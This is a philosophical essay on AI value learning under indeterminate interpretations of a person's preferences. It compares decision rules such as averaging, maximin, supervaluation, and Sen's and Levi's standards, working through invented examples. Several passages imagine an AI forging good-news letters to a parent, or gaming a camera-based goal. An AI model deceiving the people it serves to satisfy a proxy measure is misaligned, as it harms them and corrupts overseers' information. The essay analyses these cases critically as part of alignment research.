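But unanimity isn't always worth respecting. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, although either can back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing (fatally) at −5, and each prefers to fight only because he is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. They can't both be right, so a third party has no reason to approve of the duel just because both men want it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore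 require the group to follow unanimous preferences only where everyone accepts the same probabilities. The group's utilities and its beliefs are then both weighted sums of its members'.

An AI acting for Tomás meets that condition automatically, because it chooses using its own forecast of floods rather than his. The probabilities are then the same on every interpretation, and only the utility functions remain to be combined. His credences matter earlier, because they help determine which utilities fit his brain and because idealization has to start from what he believes now. Each interpretation's credences and utilities should therefore stay paired until the utility functions are combined.

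### The daughter example

Ada is an invented parent. A variable in her brain rises when things seem to be going well for her teenage daughter, and she does a great deal to keep it high. We stipulate that it stands equally well for the daughter's flourishing (developing her abilities and leading a good life), for her contentment (how she feels), or for the signs Ada receives that all is well, such as smiles and school reports. An AI has five options, with these utilities:

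| Option | Flourishing | Contentment | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave things as they are | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B: demanding education | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| C: mood treatment for the daughter | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| D: fabricated good news for Ada | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| E: modest support | 65 | 65 | 60 |

B is a school with long hours and high standards, where the daughter learns a lot and is often miserable. C keeps her cheerful but takes away her drive to do anything. In D, the AI sends Ada forged reports and happy letters, so she stops visiting, and her daughter's life falls apart. E is some tutoring and a little money. B is best on the flourishing interpretation, C on the contentment interpretation and D on the signs interpretation. E is best on none of them, but all three rank it above A, which is the only pair they agree on.

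For a real parent, the interpretation that she values her daughter would probably be better than the interpretation that she values a pile of letters. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values take as their inputs, starts from the intuition that we want other people actually to be happy, not just to look happy to us. Ku's theory could also supply reasons to reject the signs interpretation, as in Lena's case. But *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* explains that the theory builds all content up from sense data, and a missing constraint could leave a procedure stuck at that first stage. It therefore matters what each rule does when a bad interpretation gets through.

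In ordinary life nobody would notice the tie, because a girl who is doing well is usually fairly content, and a contented girl smiles and brings home decent reports. When Ada helps with the homework, she improves the girl's welfare, feelings and reports together. The move from A to E also improves all three. C instead acts directly on the daughter's feelings and D on the reports, and each neglects the rest. Ada has little power to do either, but a capable AI might have plenty. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes the same split in a system that learns about gloves through a webcam and could achieve a goal about images of gloves by putting a monitor in front of the camera.

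Ku's procedure uses a brain's responses to all possible inputs, including a question about mood treatment. That helps only if Ada's answers form a pattern. If she objects to the treatment after a conversation about exams and welcomes it after one about unhappy teenagers, even a complete record of her responses might not favour flourishing over contentment.

### Scores without a common unit

We can multiply a utility function by any positive number, or add a constant to it, without changing the preferences it describes. We can use the numbers in one column to work out how Ada would gamble. On the flourishing interpretation, she would give up a sure E for a gamble between B and A if the chance of B were more than 5 in 12, because 40 + 60 × 5/12 = 65. Doubling every number in the column doesn't change that threshold.

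Ada's choices between gambles can't show how to compare points in one column with points in another. B beats E by 35 points on the flourishing interpretation, and C beats E by 35 on the contentment interpretation, but her choices wouldn't show whether these gains are equally large. The 40s in the first row are also a convention, as is the zero of the signs column, which is assigned to a world of unrelieved bad news that isn't among the five options. There are several ways to set a common scale, but all are disputed.

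The columns must also cover the same list of worlds. On the signs interpretation, a world where the daughter thrives and a world where forged letters say she does could count as one outcome, but on the other two interpretations they are very far apart. Merging these worlds would alter the compromise, as the reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* warned. To be safe, the procedure should keep every distinction that matters on at least one admissible interpretation.

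### Before or after idealization

A procedure like Ku's could handle a tie between interpretations before idealization, after it, after adding up people's utilities, or only when the AI chooses an action.

Combining the interpretations before idealization is a problem because idealization follows a person's own standards for changing her mind, and a mixture of three utility functions has no such standards. The designers would have to combine the standards too, along with her credences, and averaged credences don't respond properly to evidence. Tomás's two credences in a flood, 0.5 and 0.25, average 0.375. A forecast that triples the odds raises that average to about 0.64, but updating each credence first gives 0.75 and 0.5, which average 0.625. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that, under mild conditions, a group can stay rational as it learns only if it combines values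 by weighted sums and beliefs by geometric averaging. Geometric averaging gives Tomás the same result whether he averages or updates first. His odds of 1 and 1/3 have a geometric mean of about 0.58, which the forecast triples to 1.73, and the updated odds of 3 and 1 also have a geometric mean of 1.73.

Idealization might also break the tie. Suppose that on the signs interpretation, Ada thinks her wants should survive learning where the signs come from. Once she hears about the forged letters, she stops wanting letters for their own sake and wants her daughter to flourish, so the third column becomes a copy of the first. An equal average of the columns favours E over B by 63.3 to 60 before this change, and B over E by 76.7 to 65 after it. If we average before idealizing, the AI's goal keeps a want that Ada would have given up.

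Ku has another reason to wait. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on Metaethical AI with Questions from Stuart*, Ku says that first-order views "don't matter that much" unless the standards people rely on in reflection endorse them. Another participant worried that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views badly underdetermined, and that status games and surroundings largely shape those views. Ku replied that the procedure avoids such distortions and follows only correct reasoning from the norms. That answers the worry about status games, but correct reasoning might still leave several possibilities open, and idealization could then increase the number of admissible utility functions.

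Pooling the continuations from every interpretation and applying Ku's weighting of simulated continuations would still require a rule for weighting the interpretations. How likely a continuation is depends only on the physics of the brain, but how good its decisions are by Ada's standards, and how free it is from distortion, depend on what her thoughts are about. The continuation in which she gives up the letters, for example, might count as good reasoning on one interpretation and as a distortion on another.

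### Before or after adding people up

The next choice is whether to combine each person's interpretations before adding up people's utilities, or afterwards. Take Ada and a neighbour, Ben, and two schemes of interpretation that each cover both of them. The numbers are invented, and for the moment we treat them as comparable:

| Option | Ada, scheme 1 | Ada, scheme 2 | Ben, scheme 1 | Ben, scheme 2 |
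|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights, averaging gives the same result in either order. If we average first, X is worth 5 to each person and Y is worth 4, so the totals are 10 and 8. If we add up the people first, X is worth 10 on each scheme and Y is worth 8, and the averages are again 10 and 8. This holds for any number of people *k*, schemes *i* and fixed weights *w*ᵢ, because

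Σₖ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *u*ᵢₖ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σₖ *u*ᵢₖ.

It can fail if the designers rescale each person's average before adding, which is why the scales have to stay fixed.

Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, does depend on the order. If we apply it to each person first, X has a worst case of 0 for both Ada and Ben, while Y has a worst case of 4 for each, so Y wins 8 to 0. If we add Ada's and Ben's values together first, X is worth 10 on both schemes and Y is worth 8, so X wins.

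Bargaining has the same problem. A standard rule, due to John Nash, treats the interpretations as parties and picks the option with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point, which is what they get if they can't agree and is set here at 0. For Ada, X gives 10 × 0 = 0 and Y gives 4 × 4 = 16, and Ben's products are the same, so both bargains settle on Y. If we add the two people's values first, X gives 10 × 10 = 100 and Y gives 8 × 8 = 64, so the bargain settles on X. If lotteries are allowed, the results still differ, because each person's own bargain gives Y with probability 5/6, while the bargain after adding gives X for certain.

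Which order is better depends on what the caution is meant to protect. Under each scheme, X leaves either Ada or Ben with nothing, so a designer who wants to protect each person from being misinterpreted should combine within each person first. A designer who cares only about the total should add across people first, because X totals 10 under both schemes.

*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) describes a similar pattern in social choices under uncertainty, which can be judged before or after the outcome is known. Myerson proved that a rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies a linearity condition and never leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Replacing linearity with a weaker condition, and requiring that irrelevant alternatives make no difference, also allows egalitarian rules. His theorems are about people and uncertain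 events, so they don't apply directly to interpretations, but they suggest that the trouble with maximin isn't specific to our numbers.

A designer could also put off combining the interpretations and keep the whole set while summing across people. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all maximize expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends this to individuals who each have a set of utility functions. If society follows unanimous preferences and a technical condition holds, each function in society's set is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. The paper discusses people who can't make up their minds and people whose preferences we only partly know, but the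 mathematics also applies to ties between interpretations.

Their sets include every mixture of the functions in them. Williams thinks it would be "utterly ad hoc" to require this when the set comes from indeterminacy. The dispute makes no difference if we only look for unanimous agreement, since whatever is better on all three of Ada's interpretations is better on every mixture of them. It does matter for a rule that permits any option that is best on some member of the set. E is best on the equal mixture but on none of the three interpretations, so this rule permits E only if the set includes mixtures.

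If we wait until the AI chooses an action to combine the interpretations, we must also decide whether to combine them before or after averaging over uncertain outcomes. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that welfare economists can consider preferences *ex ante* or *ex post*, before or after uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to decide between B and C. The toss has expected utilities of 60, 65 and 55 on Ada's three interpretations, all above the 40 for A (doing nothing), so it is determinately better than A. But B is worse than A on the contentment interpretation, and C is worse than A on the flourishing one, so neither result of the toss is determinately better than A. Maximin applied to the expected utilities gives the toss 55, which ranks it above A. If we instead take the worst case for each result, 30 for B and 20 for C, and then average, the toss gets 25 and ranks below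 A. An equal average of the interpretations gives the toss 60 in either order.

### One scheme for everyone?

For Ada and Ben, maximin's choice depended on the order only because each scheme applied to both of them. If we could use scheme 2 for Ada and scheme 1 for Ben, the total for X could fall to 0, and maximin would choose Y in either order. So we need to know whether the same scheme has to apply to everybody.

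Lewis came to think that it does, at least for people of the same kind. In a postscript to his paper on Karl, he says he stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". He thinks we should look for a scheme that assigns attitudes to people based on their total physical state at a time. The best scheme is the one that does best overall across Karl, others of his kind, and the ways they might have been. Karl's attitudes are whatever that scheme assigns him, as with the defective calculator.

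Lewis admits that it seems odd for what Ada wants to depend on what causes what in other people's heads. He also allows that human brains might differ so much in their hardware that the relevant kind contains only Karl and his possible counterparts. A shared scheme would then make little difference, though Lewis would still not adopt the individual approach on principle. Ku, by contrast, matches each brain to its own decision algorithm.

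Even on Ku's approach, ties in different brains aren't independent, because the designers weigh compression against coherence the same way for everyone. If they changed that weighting to choose between revenge and protection for Ivan, they would also change how we interpret anyone else with a similar trade-off.

Correlation between the random choices made for different people matters most in a large population. Suppose 900 parents have brains with the same three tied interpretations as Ada's, and an AI must choose one of the five policies for all their families by adding up the parents' utilities on a common scale. If it picks an interpretation at random for each parent separately, the picks largely average out. About 300 parents fall under each interpretation, and E almost always wins, with a total of about 57,000 against 54,000 for B or C. If it picks one interpretation at random and applies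 it to all 900, it chooses B, C or D with equal probability, and never E.

### Tests for a rule

A rule for handling ties should first of all tell the AI what to do. The only ranking that all of Ada's interpretations share is E above A, so a rule that relies on unanimity alone can't choose between B, C, D and E. If the AI must act anyway, something else will determine its choice, perhaps the order in which a programmer listed the options.

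The verdict shouldn't depend on arbitrary scales or counts. On the scales in the table, an equally weighted average favours E. If we multiply the signs column by 4, which changes no preference on that interpretation, the average favours D, with 133.3 against 123.3 for E. The average also depends on how we count interpretations. If a philosopher persuades us that "contentment" covers two admissible interpretations that agree on the score of each of the five options, there are four columns, and the average favours C, with 70 against 63.75 for E. Williams measures degrees of truth by the proportion of sharpenings on which a claim is true, and says that where there are infinitely many, we need some measure over them. The choice of measure needs a justification.

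A rule should also be consistent over time. Williams describes Alpha, who cares only about himself and will soon enter a machine from which someone called Omega will emerge. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that will make Omega rich, then offers to refund half his money if he cancels. Investing is the better choice if Alpha is Omega, and cancelling is better if he isn't. If he invests as if he were Omega and then cancels as if he weren't, he ends up with a utility of 5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't. Refusing the investment would have given him 10 or −90, so he is worse off by 5 either way. An AI could leave Ada worse off in the same way if it paid the fees for B on the flourishing interpretation, then withdrew her daughter on the contentment interpretation and forfeited the money.

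Finally, one odd interpretation shouldn't control the result. On the three interpretations in the table, maximin chooses E, whose worst score is 60. Suppose we add a fourth, on which Ada wants nothing in her life to change, that gives A a score of 100 and every other option 0. Maximin now chooses A, and so does an equal average, by 55 to 47.5. If the fourth interpretation is admissible only because someone forgot to write down a constraint, Ada's daughter loses the tutoring because of a mistake about how much Ada likes routine.

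## Acting only on what every interpretation agrees on

Ada's three interpretations differ on almost everything, but on all of them modest support for her daughter (E) is better than leaving things as they are (A). An AI could act on such agreements and treat every other comparison as unsettled. This idea comes from *supervaluation*, the rule that a claim holds determinately only if it holds on every admissible interpretation. Philosophers developed the rule for names that refer to nothing and for vague words, so applying it to values takes some extra steps.

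### Pegasus, pink and red

"Pegasus has a white hind leg" seems neither true nor false, because Pegasus doesn't exist. Van Fraassen's *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* (1966), the original account of supervaluation, shows that ordinary logic can still hold when some sentences have no truth value. We first fill in the missing truth values in every possible way, so one valuation makes the sentence true and another makes it false. Then we keep only what all the valuations have in common. They differ on the sentence about the leg, so it gets no truth value. But "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he doesn't" is true on all of them, so it is true.

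Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, applied the method to vague words. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "it is pink" and "it is red" are both indefinite. "It is pink and it is red" should be false, because nothing can be both, while "it is pink and it is pink" should be indefinite, because it only repeats the first claim. Both join two indefinite sentences with "and", so no truth table with a third value for "indefinite" can get both right. Fine instead considers all the ways of making the two words completely precise, and counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every one of them. When we move the boundary of "pink", the boundary of "red" moves with it, so on every precise version the blob is one colour or the other and never both.

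Fine calls these links between borderline claims penumbral connections, and interpretations of a brain have them too. It is indeterminate whether Ada cares most about her daughter's flourishing, and also whether she cares most about her daughter's contentment, but she doesn't care most about both under any interpretation.

Ideas about vagueness extend fairly easily to indeterminate content. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* takes the example of "heavier than" before Newton, when nobody distinguished mass from weight, and argues that it is best to conclude that the phrase "sort of stood for" both having more mass and having more weight. If one object has both more mass and more weight than another, it is determinately heavier in the old sense. If a rock on the moon has more mass but less weight than a rock on earth, there is no fact about which is heavier in that sense.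 Ada's inner variable is indeterminate in the same way among flourishing, contentment and signs.

One objection is that there must be a fact of the matter about what Ada wants. Either she wants above all that her daughter should flourish, or she doesn't. If she does, then she determinately does, and if she doesn't, then she determinately doesn't. The same paper attributes an argument of this form to Timothy Williamson, using the question of whether a moderately well-off man is rich. On Fine's account, the first premise is true, but the argument fails because the second is mistaken. On the flourishing interpretation, Ada does want this above all, but it's false that she determinately does, because the other two interpretations disagree. "If she does, then she determinately does" is therefore false on the flourishing interpretation.

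### From truths to rankings

To carry the rule over to values, we apply it to claims of the form "*x* is better than *y*". With extracted utility functions *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, option *x* is *determinately better* than option *y* if

*u*ᵢ(*x*) > *u*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i*.

This gives a partial ordering. If *x* is determinately better than *y*, and *y* than *z*, then *x* is determinately better than *z*. But many pairs have no ranking. The ordering ranks only one of the ten pairs among Ada's five options.

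Two options can be unranked without being equally good. Suppose the demanding school (B) adds a free afternoon worth one extra point on every interpretation. The new B is determinately better than the old one, but it is still neither better nor worse than the mood treatment (C). If B and C had been equal, the free afternoon would have put B ahead. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes someone who can't decide whether to give a bag of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Williams notes that an extra penny for one of them wouldn't settle the choice.

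The definition is slightly too demanding because it requires a strict improvement on every interpretation. Suppose the AI could improve the tutoring in a way that Ada never heard about. The change would help on the flourishing and contentment interpretations and make no difference on the signs interpretation, so it would be unreasonable to ignore it. A designer could also discard an option whenever another is at least as good on every interpretation and better on at least one. This doesn't affect any of Ada's five options, because the only two that tie on any interpretation are C and E, which both score 60 for signs.

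"One of these options is best" is true on all three interpretations, but no option is best on all three. Fine's treatment of baldness has the same structure. On every precise meaning of "bald", there is a number of hairs at which one more hair makes a man no longer bald, but the number varies with the meaning. So it is true that there is such a number, although no particular number is determinately the one. Likewise, in Ada's case it is determinately true that some option is better than E, but that option is B on one interpretation, C on another, and the forged letters (D) on the third.

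### Two standards of permission

An ordering with gaps doesn't by itself determine what the AI may do. There are two well-known ways to turn it into permissions, and they give different results for E.

One comes from the economist Amartya Sen's work on maximizing. *Reason and Justice* distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. None of Ada's options is determinately optimal, but several are maximal. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, so they can't always wait to find an optimal option. On Sen's standard, the AI may take any option unless another is determinately better. This rules out A and leaves B, C, D and E.

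The other standard comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. In *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities* (2000), he discusses agents who have several probability functions, and permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of them. If we replace the probability functions with extracted utility functions, the AI may take an option only if some interpretation ranks it first, which leaves B, C and D. Williams adopts a version of this standard for indeterminacy.

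| Option | Is another option determinately better? | Is it best on some interpretation? | Sen's standard | Levi's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave things as they are | Yes, E | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| B: demanding education | No | Yes, flourishing | Allowed | Allowed |
| C: mood treatment | No | Yes, contentment | Allowed | Allowed |
| D: fabricated good news | No | Yes, signs | Allowed | Allowed |
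| E: modest support | No | No | Allowed | Forbidden |

The two standards differ only in the order of "some" and "every". Sen's forbids *x* if

there is some *y* such that, for every *i*, *u*ᵢ(*y*) > *u*ᵢ(*x*),

and Levi's forbids *x* if

for every *i*, there is some *y* such that *u*ᵢ(*y*) > *u*ᵢ(*x*).

Sen's standard therefore rules out *x* only if a single option beats it on every interpretation. Levi's rules out *x* if at least one option beats it on each interpretation, even if that option differs between interpretations.

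A serious argument for Levi's standard is that Ada would not pick E from this list on any interpretation, so an AI that chooses E is determinately not doing what she would most want. But an AI that rejects E has to choose B, C or D instead, and each of those is worse than E on at least one interpretation. B, for example, scores 35 points lower than E on the contentment interpretation and 10 points lower on the signs interpretation.

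Levi's standard would forbid even a compromise that scored 99 on all three interpretations, because B, C and D each score 100 on one. It would still allow the forged letters, which score 0 on the other two. That looks like a strong reason to prefer Sen's standard when the indeterminacy concerns what someone values.

Levi would not accept this result, because his sets include mixtures, and the 99-point compromise and E are both best on the equal mixture. His standard forbids both options only if the set excludes mixtures, as Williams prefers. A designer who prefers Levi's standard has to decide whether a mixture of three readings of Ada is an admissible reading of her. It is hard to see how it could be, since a mixture describes a woman who trades her daughter's flourishing against letters at a fixed rate, and by assumption none of the interpretations that passed the tests describes her that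 way.

Even with mixtures included, Sen's and Levi's standards can differ on which options they allow. Suppose E isn't available but a weaker compromise is, with scores of 55, 55 and 52. No single option beats it on all three interpretations, so Sen's standard allows it. But the coin toss between B and C scores 60, 65 and 55, which is better on every interpretation. On any mixture, either B or C does at least as well as the coin toss, so the weaker compromise is never the best option and Levi's standard forbids it. Comparing options two at a time misses this unless the coin toss is one of the options. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues examine such limits in Levi's original setting of sets of probabilities. A criterion from the statistician Augustin, also for probabilities, falls between the two standards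 by limiting how far a maximal option may depart from Levi's requirement.

The standards also differ on whether the AI may do nothing. If we take E off the list and ignore coin tosses, A becomes maximal, because B, C and D are each worse than A on some interpretation. Sen's standard then allows the AI to leave Ada's family alone, but Levi's requires it to choose among the school, the treatment and the letters, because A is not the best option on any interpretation.

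### What the rule leaves out

The main attraction of acting only on agreement is that the designers don't need to choose weights for the interpretations or a common scale. Rescaling the signs column or counting "contentment" twice changed the result of an equal average, but neither affects any comparison within a column, so neither changes what the interpretations agree on.

The rule also avoids verdicts that no interpretation supports. In an equally weighted average, B and C each score 60, which would make the school and the mood treatment equally good for Ada. But their scores differ by at least 10 points on every interpretation.

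Another advantage follows from what Fine calls stability, the requirement that a definite truth remain true when we make our words more precise. If researchers later find a constraint that rules out an interpretation, every determinate comparison still holds and new ones may appear. If they rule out the signs interpretation, for example, E is still determinately better than A, and every other option becomes determinately better than D. If an AI had already paid for the tutoring because E beat A, that reason would still hold. An equal average is less stable, since it favours E over B with all three interpretations but gives them 65 points each with the remaining two.

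### Too few answers and too much permission

The rule gives no guidance on the other nine pairs. The interpretations may also stop agreeing precisely when an AI is most powerful. If Ada's daughter had appendicitis, and Ada would hear what happened either way, all three interpretations would favour an operation. But if the AI could leave the girl untreated and send Ada cheerful messages, the signs interpretation would no longer favour the operation.

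A more worrying objection is that both standards allow D, the forged letters. D is the worst of the five options on two of the three interpretations, but being best on the third is enough for it to be permitted. Allowing an option can also combine badly with other instructions. If the designers tell the AI to take the cheapest permitted option, it will probably forge the letters, since that costs less than hiring a tutor.

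One reply is that these complaints fail to separate reporting what Ada values from choosing an action. If there is no fact about whether she would prefer B or C, a correct report leaves that pair unranked, and any ranking of it would be made up. The designers can then use a further rule to choose an action. This separation at least makes clear which parts of the AI's goal come from Ada and which from its designers. It also constrains the further rule, because no interpretation of Ada's brain supports ranking A above E.

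Levi's own theory has two stages of this kind. The first finds the permitted options, and the second picks the one with the best worst case. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* discusses the approach in connection with Daniel Ellsberg's bets, in which people tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones. A set of probabilities can make that preference permissible, but it doesn't explain why anyone has it. Levi explains it by a secondary concern for security, which breaks ties among permitted options.

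For Ada, the result of Levi's second stage depends on which options survive the first. If only B, C and D survive, it picks B, whose worst score is 30. If the set includes mixtures, E also survives and wins with a worst score of 60. Both results rely on comparing scores across columns, so the second stage requires the common scale that the first stage did without. A further rule can therefore complete the target, but the designers still have to make the hard choice.

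Williams suggests a less strict reading of the second stage. A permissible action can still be reckless, biased or overcautious, and Levi's concern for the worst case might tell us only how to avoid being reckless. This fits D rather well. An AI that forges the letters hasn't gone against anything Ada determinately prefers, but it has taken an option that is terrible on most readings of her when a decent option was available. However, the designers would have to teach the AI to care about being reckless, because the interpretations of Ada don't supply that concern.

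### Doubtful interpretations

Adding an interpretation can remove agreements but never create them. The last section ended with a fourth interpretation, on which Ada wants nothing in her life to change, so A scores 100 and everything else 0. If we include it, E is no longer determinately better than A. No option is then determinately better than any other, and Sen's standard allows all five. Including an interpretation on which Ada wants the opposite of what she wants on the flourishing interpretation would go further and prevent agreement on comparisons of any kind, because whatever is better on one of the two is worse on the other.

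In one way, the rule handles the fourth interpretation better than maximin or an equal average, which both switched to A. Under the rule, the AI may still choose E. The odd interpretation can prevent agreement, but the AI doesn't have to follow it unless the designers have also told the AI not to interfere without a determinate reason.

New interpretations may also turn up later. After Newton distinguished mass from weight, Einstein's work showed that "more massive" was still indeterminate, because it could mean having more rest mass or having more momentum per unit velocity. An AI that understood minds far better than we do might find similar distinctions within "flourishing", and some comparisons that now look determinate would then become indeterminate.

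All this assumes a definite list of admissible interpretations, and there may not be one. Two interpretations of Ivan's campaign against the driver were both admissible when the weight on compression could range from about 0.4 to about 0.6, but nothing makes 0.6 the exact limit. An interpretation that wins only at 0.61 is a borderline case of an admissible one. Fine discusses the same problem for vague words, calling it higher-order vagueness. If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man and James has slightly less hair, James may be a borderline case of a borderline case. "Bald" then has no definite set of precise meanings, only a set of acceptable sets, and perhaps a further set of those.

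Fine proposes to stop the regress by counting anything that seems at all like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. A claim is then true only if it is true under every specification admitted this way. (Fine has since developed a different approach to vagueness, which focuses on whole ranges of cases rather than single ones.) This is a cautious policy for someone deciding what to assert, because admitting more meanings lets us claim less.

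For an AI deciding what to do, the same policy is permissive. Suppose it is doubtful whether the signs interpretation is admissible. If we leave it out, every other option is determinately better than the forged letters, and both standards forbid them. If we follow Fine and include it, both standards allow the letters. A cautious designer might therefore use two lists of interpretations, one with the doubtful ones and one without. The AI would call an option determinately better only if it was better on every interpretation in the longer list, but would take an option like D only if an interpretation in the shorter list supported it. This would rule out the letters. It would also require a boundary between clear and doubtful interpretations, which may be as vague as the one between admissible and inadmissible interpretations, although a designer could make the doubtful category wide in both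 directions.

### When there is no fact about what to do

If the AI ought to do what is best for Ada, and there is no fact about what is best for her, then there may be no fact about what it ought to do. *Indeterminate Oughts* discusses this problem for people. Suppose you told Mary at a party that you would vote for her. You remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous and you were fairly drunk, so it is indeterminate whether you promised. Fred has better policies, so you ought to vote for Mary if you promised and for Fred if you didn't. According to Williams, Susanna Rinard's approach to indeterminate belief would only imply that it is indeterminate how you should act, which may be true, but you would still have to decide how to vote.

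Williams considers forbidding anything that isn't determinately permissible, but objects that nobody can follow the advice to "do neither". The problem is even clearer for the AI if its duty is to do what is best for Ada, because then no option is determinately permissible. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, since A is determinately not best. Williams therefore proposes that you may do anything that isn't determinately wrong, arguing that whichever way you vote, a critic could blame you only by taking a side on whether you made a promise, a question that has no answer.

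Applied to the AI, this protects B, C and D from criticism but not A or E, just as Levi's standard did. It protects D only from criticism based solely on Ada's values, so someone who thinks forging letters is wrong in itself can still object.

But the result depends on the duty we started with. Suppose the AI's duty is instead to serve Ada's values better than leaving things alone would. E determinately fulfils this duty, while B, C and D may not, since each is worse than A on at least one interpretation. Williams discusses a similar choice, in which you have promised a bower bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-bluish fork. Neither would be determinately wrong, but a good person brings the spoon, because only the spoon is sure to keep the promise. By the same reasoning, the AI should choose E. However, an AI built to maximize a utility function has the first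 duty, so designers who want it to choose the tutoring for this reason would have to give it the second duty instead.

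## Choosing one interpretation arbitrarily

None of Ada's five options is best on all three interpretations of her, so an AI that has to do what is best for her can't rely on what the interpretations agree on. It could instead pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. Williams has worked out how this could be rational, starting from Alpha and the broker.

### The Cabinet

Alpha's machine comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who called it the Cabinet. Alpha goes in and Omega comes out, and there is no fact about whether they are the same person. The broker would make Omega rich for about $100, which Alpha would otherwise spend on a party.

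Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a utility of −100, then adds 100 for further years of life, 100 for riches and 10 for the party:

| Option | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet instead gave Alpha a 50 percent chance of surviving and otherwise replaced him with someone else, he could average each row. Investing would be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But when it is indeterminate whether he survives, he has no such probability, so there is no obvious way to combine the columns.

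Suppose we repeatedly offered Alpha the chance to invest, wiping his memory between offers and sometimes changing the prize. He might always invest, never invest, or invest only when the prize was above some threshold. He might also sometimes invest and sometimes refuse, even for the same prize. Williams wants to show how this last pattern could be rational, and motivates it by eliminating the others. If Alpha never invests, he treats Omega as a stranger, which amounts to assuming that he won't survive, while always investing assumes that he will. Williams argues that a threshold makes the most sense on theories that replace classical logic with degrees of truth, so philosophers who reject those theories have a reason to reject the threshold too.

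### Caprice and Randomize

Williams starts with Caprice, which is Levi's standard without the mixtures. It permits any option that ranks first on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or reject, and the AI may choose the demanding school (B), the mood treatment (C) or the forged letters (D), but not E. The name comes from Brian Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* (2021) defends a similar rule and argues that nothing supports a stricter requirement, as long as the description of each outcome includes the option's risk.

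Caprice also permits Alpha to follow the same sharpening every time. In Ada's case, it would permit a programmer to favour the signs interpretation for every parent because letters are easy to forge. Williams therefore adds a second, stricter rule, Randomize, which requires the agent to choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of sharpenings that rank it first. If Ada's three interpretations have equal shares, B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance and E has none.

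These chances don't depend on a common scale. Multiplying the signs column by 4 made an equal average favour D, but it doesn't change which option is best on any interpretation. An odd interpretation also has limited influence. If we add the one on which Ada wants nothing to change, Randomize gives A a one-in-four chance, whereas maximin chose A outright. However, we still have to decide how to count interpretations. If "contentment" covers two interpretations, the chance of C rises to one-half and B and D fall to one-quarter each.

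### Picking at random and tossing a coin

If you have to choose between two equally good cupcakes, a friend might sensibly tell you to pick one at random. You would then simply take one of them, without having been disposed beforehand to take that one. "At random" describes how you choose, as "quickly" or "confidently" would. Williams points out that the friend isn't telling you to toss a coin. Tossing a coin is a third option, no better than taking either cupcake, so adding it would only turn a two-way tie into a three-way one.

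The distinction affects what Alpha may do. Suppose the broker will pay him a few dollars, worth 1 point, to let a fair coin decide whether he invests. If he is Omega, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 from investing. If he isn't, it is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, which is less than the −90 from rejecting. Caprice therefore forbids the toss, although picking at random gives him the same chances of investing and rejecting. Williams finds this puzzling but sees no argument that it is wrong.

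Designers who build a random draw into a value-extraction procedure are choosing to toss a coin. On the flourishing interpretation, they would do better to build in flourishing, and the same goes for the other two interpretations, so Caprice forbids the draw. They could instead pick an interpretation themselves, or build an AI that picks at random in Williams's sense. But it is hard to say whether a random number generator inside an AI is part of how the AI chooses or a coin that it tosses. Williams drew the distinction for people, who can pick a cupcake without consulting any device.

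### The buyback

Caprice and Randomize have problems when one choice follows another. For example, the broker might offer Alpha half his money back for cancelling the deal. The refund would pay for a mediocre party, worth 5 points.

| Course of action | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Reject at the start | 10 | −90 |
| Invest, then refuse the refund | 100 | −100 |
| Invest, then accept the refund | 5 | −95 |

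Caprice permits Alpha to invest and then permits him to take the refund, even though doing both is worse on either sharpening than rejecting the investment at the start. If Alpha makes each choice by a separate fair coin flip, he will do both a quarter of the time.

One repair is to apply Caprice to whole sequences of actions, as Weatherson's own version does. A sequence is then permissible only if it is the best one on a single sharpening, and no sharpening favours investing and then cancelling. But Alpha doesn't know what offers he will get, so he would need a plan for every situation that could arise. Williams calls someone who can make such a plan a hyperplanner. An ordinary person can no more follow advice to adopt such a plan than a poor darts player can follow advice to hit the bullseye from twenty metres.

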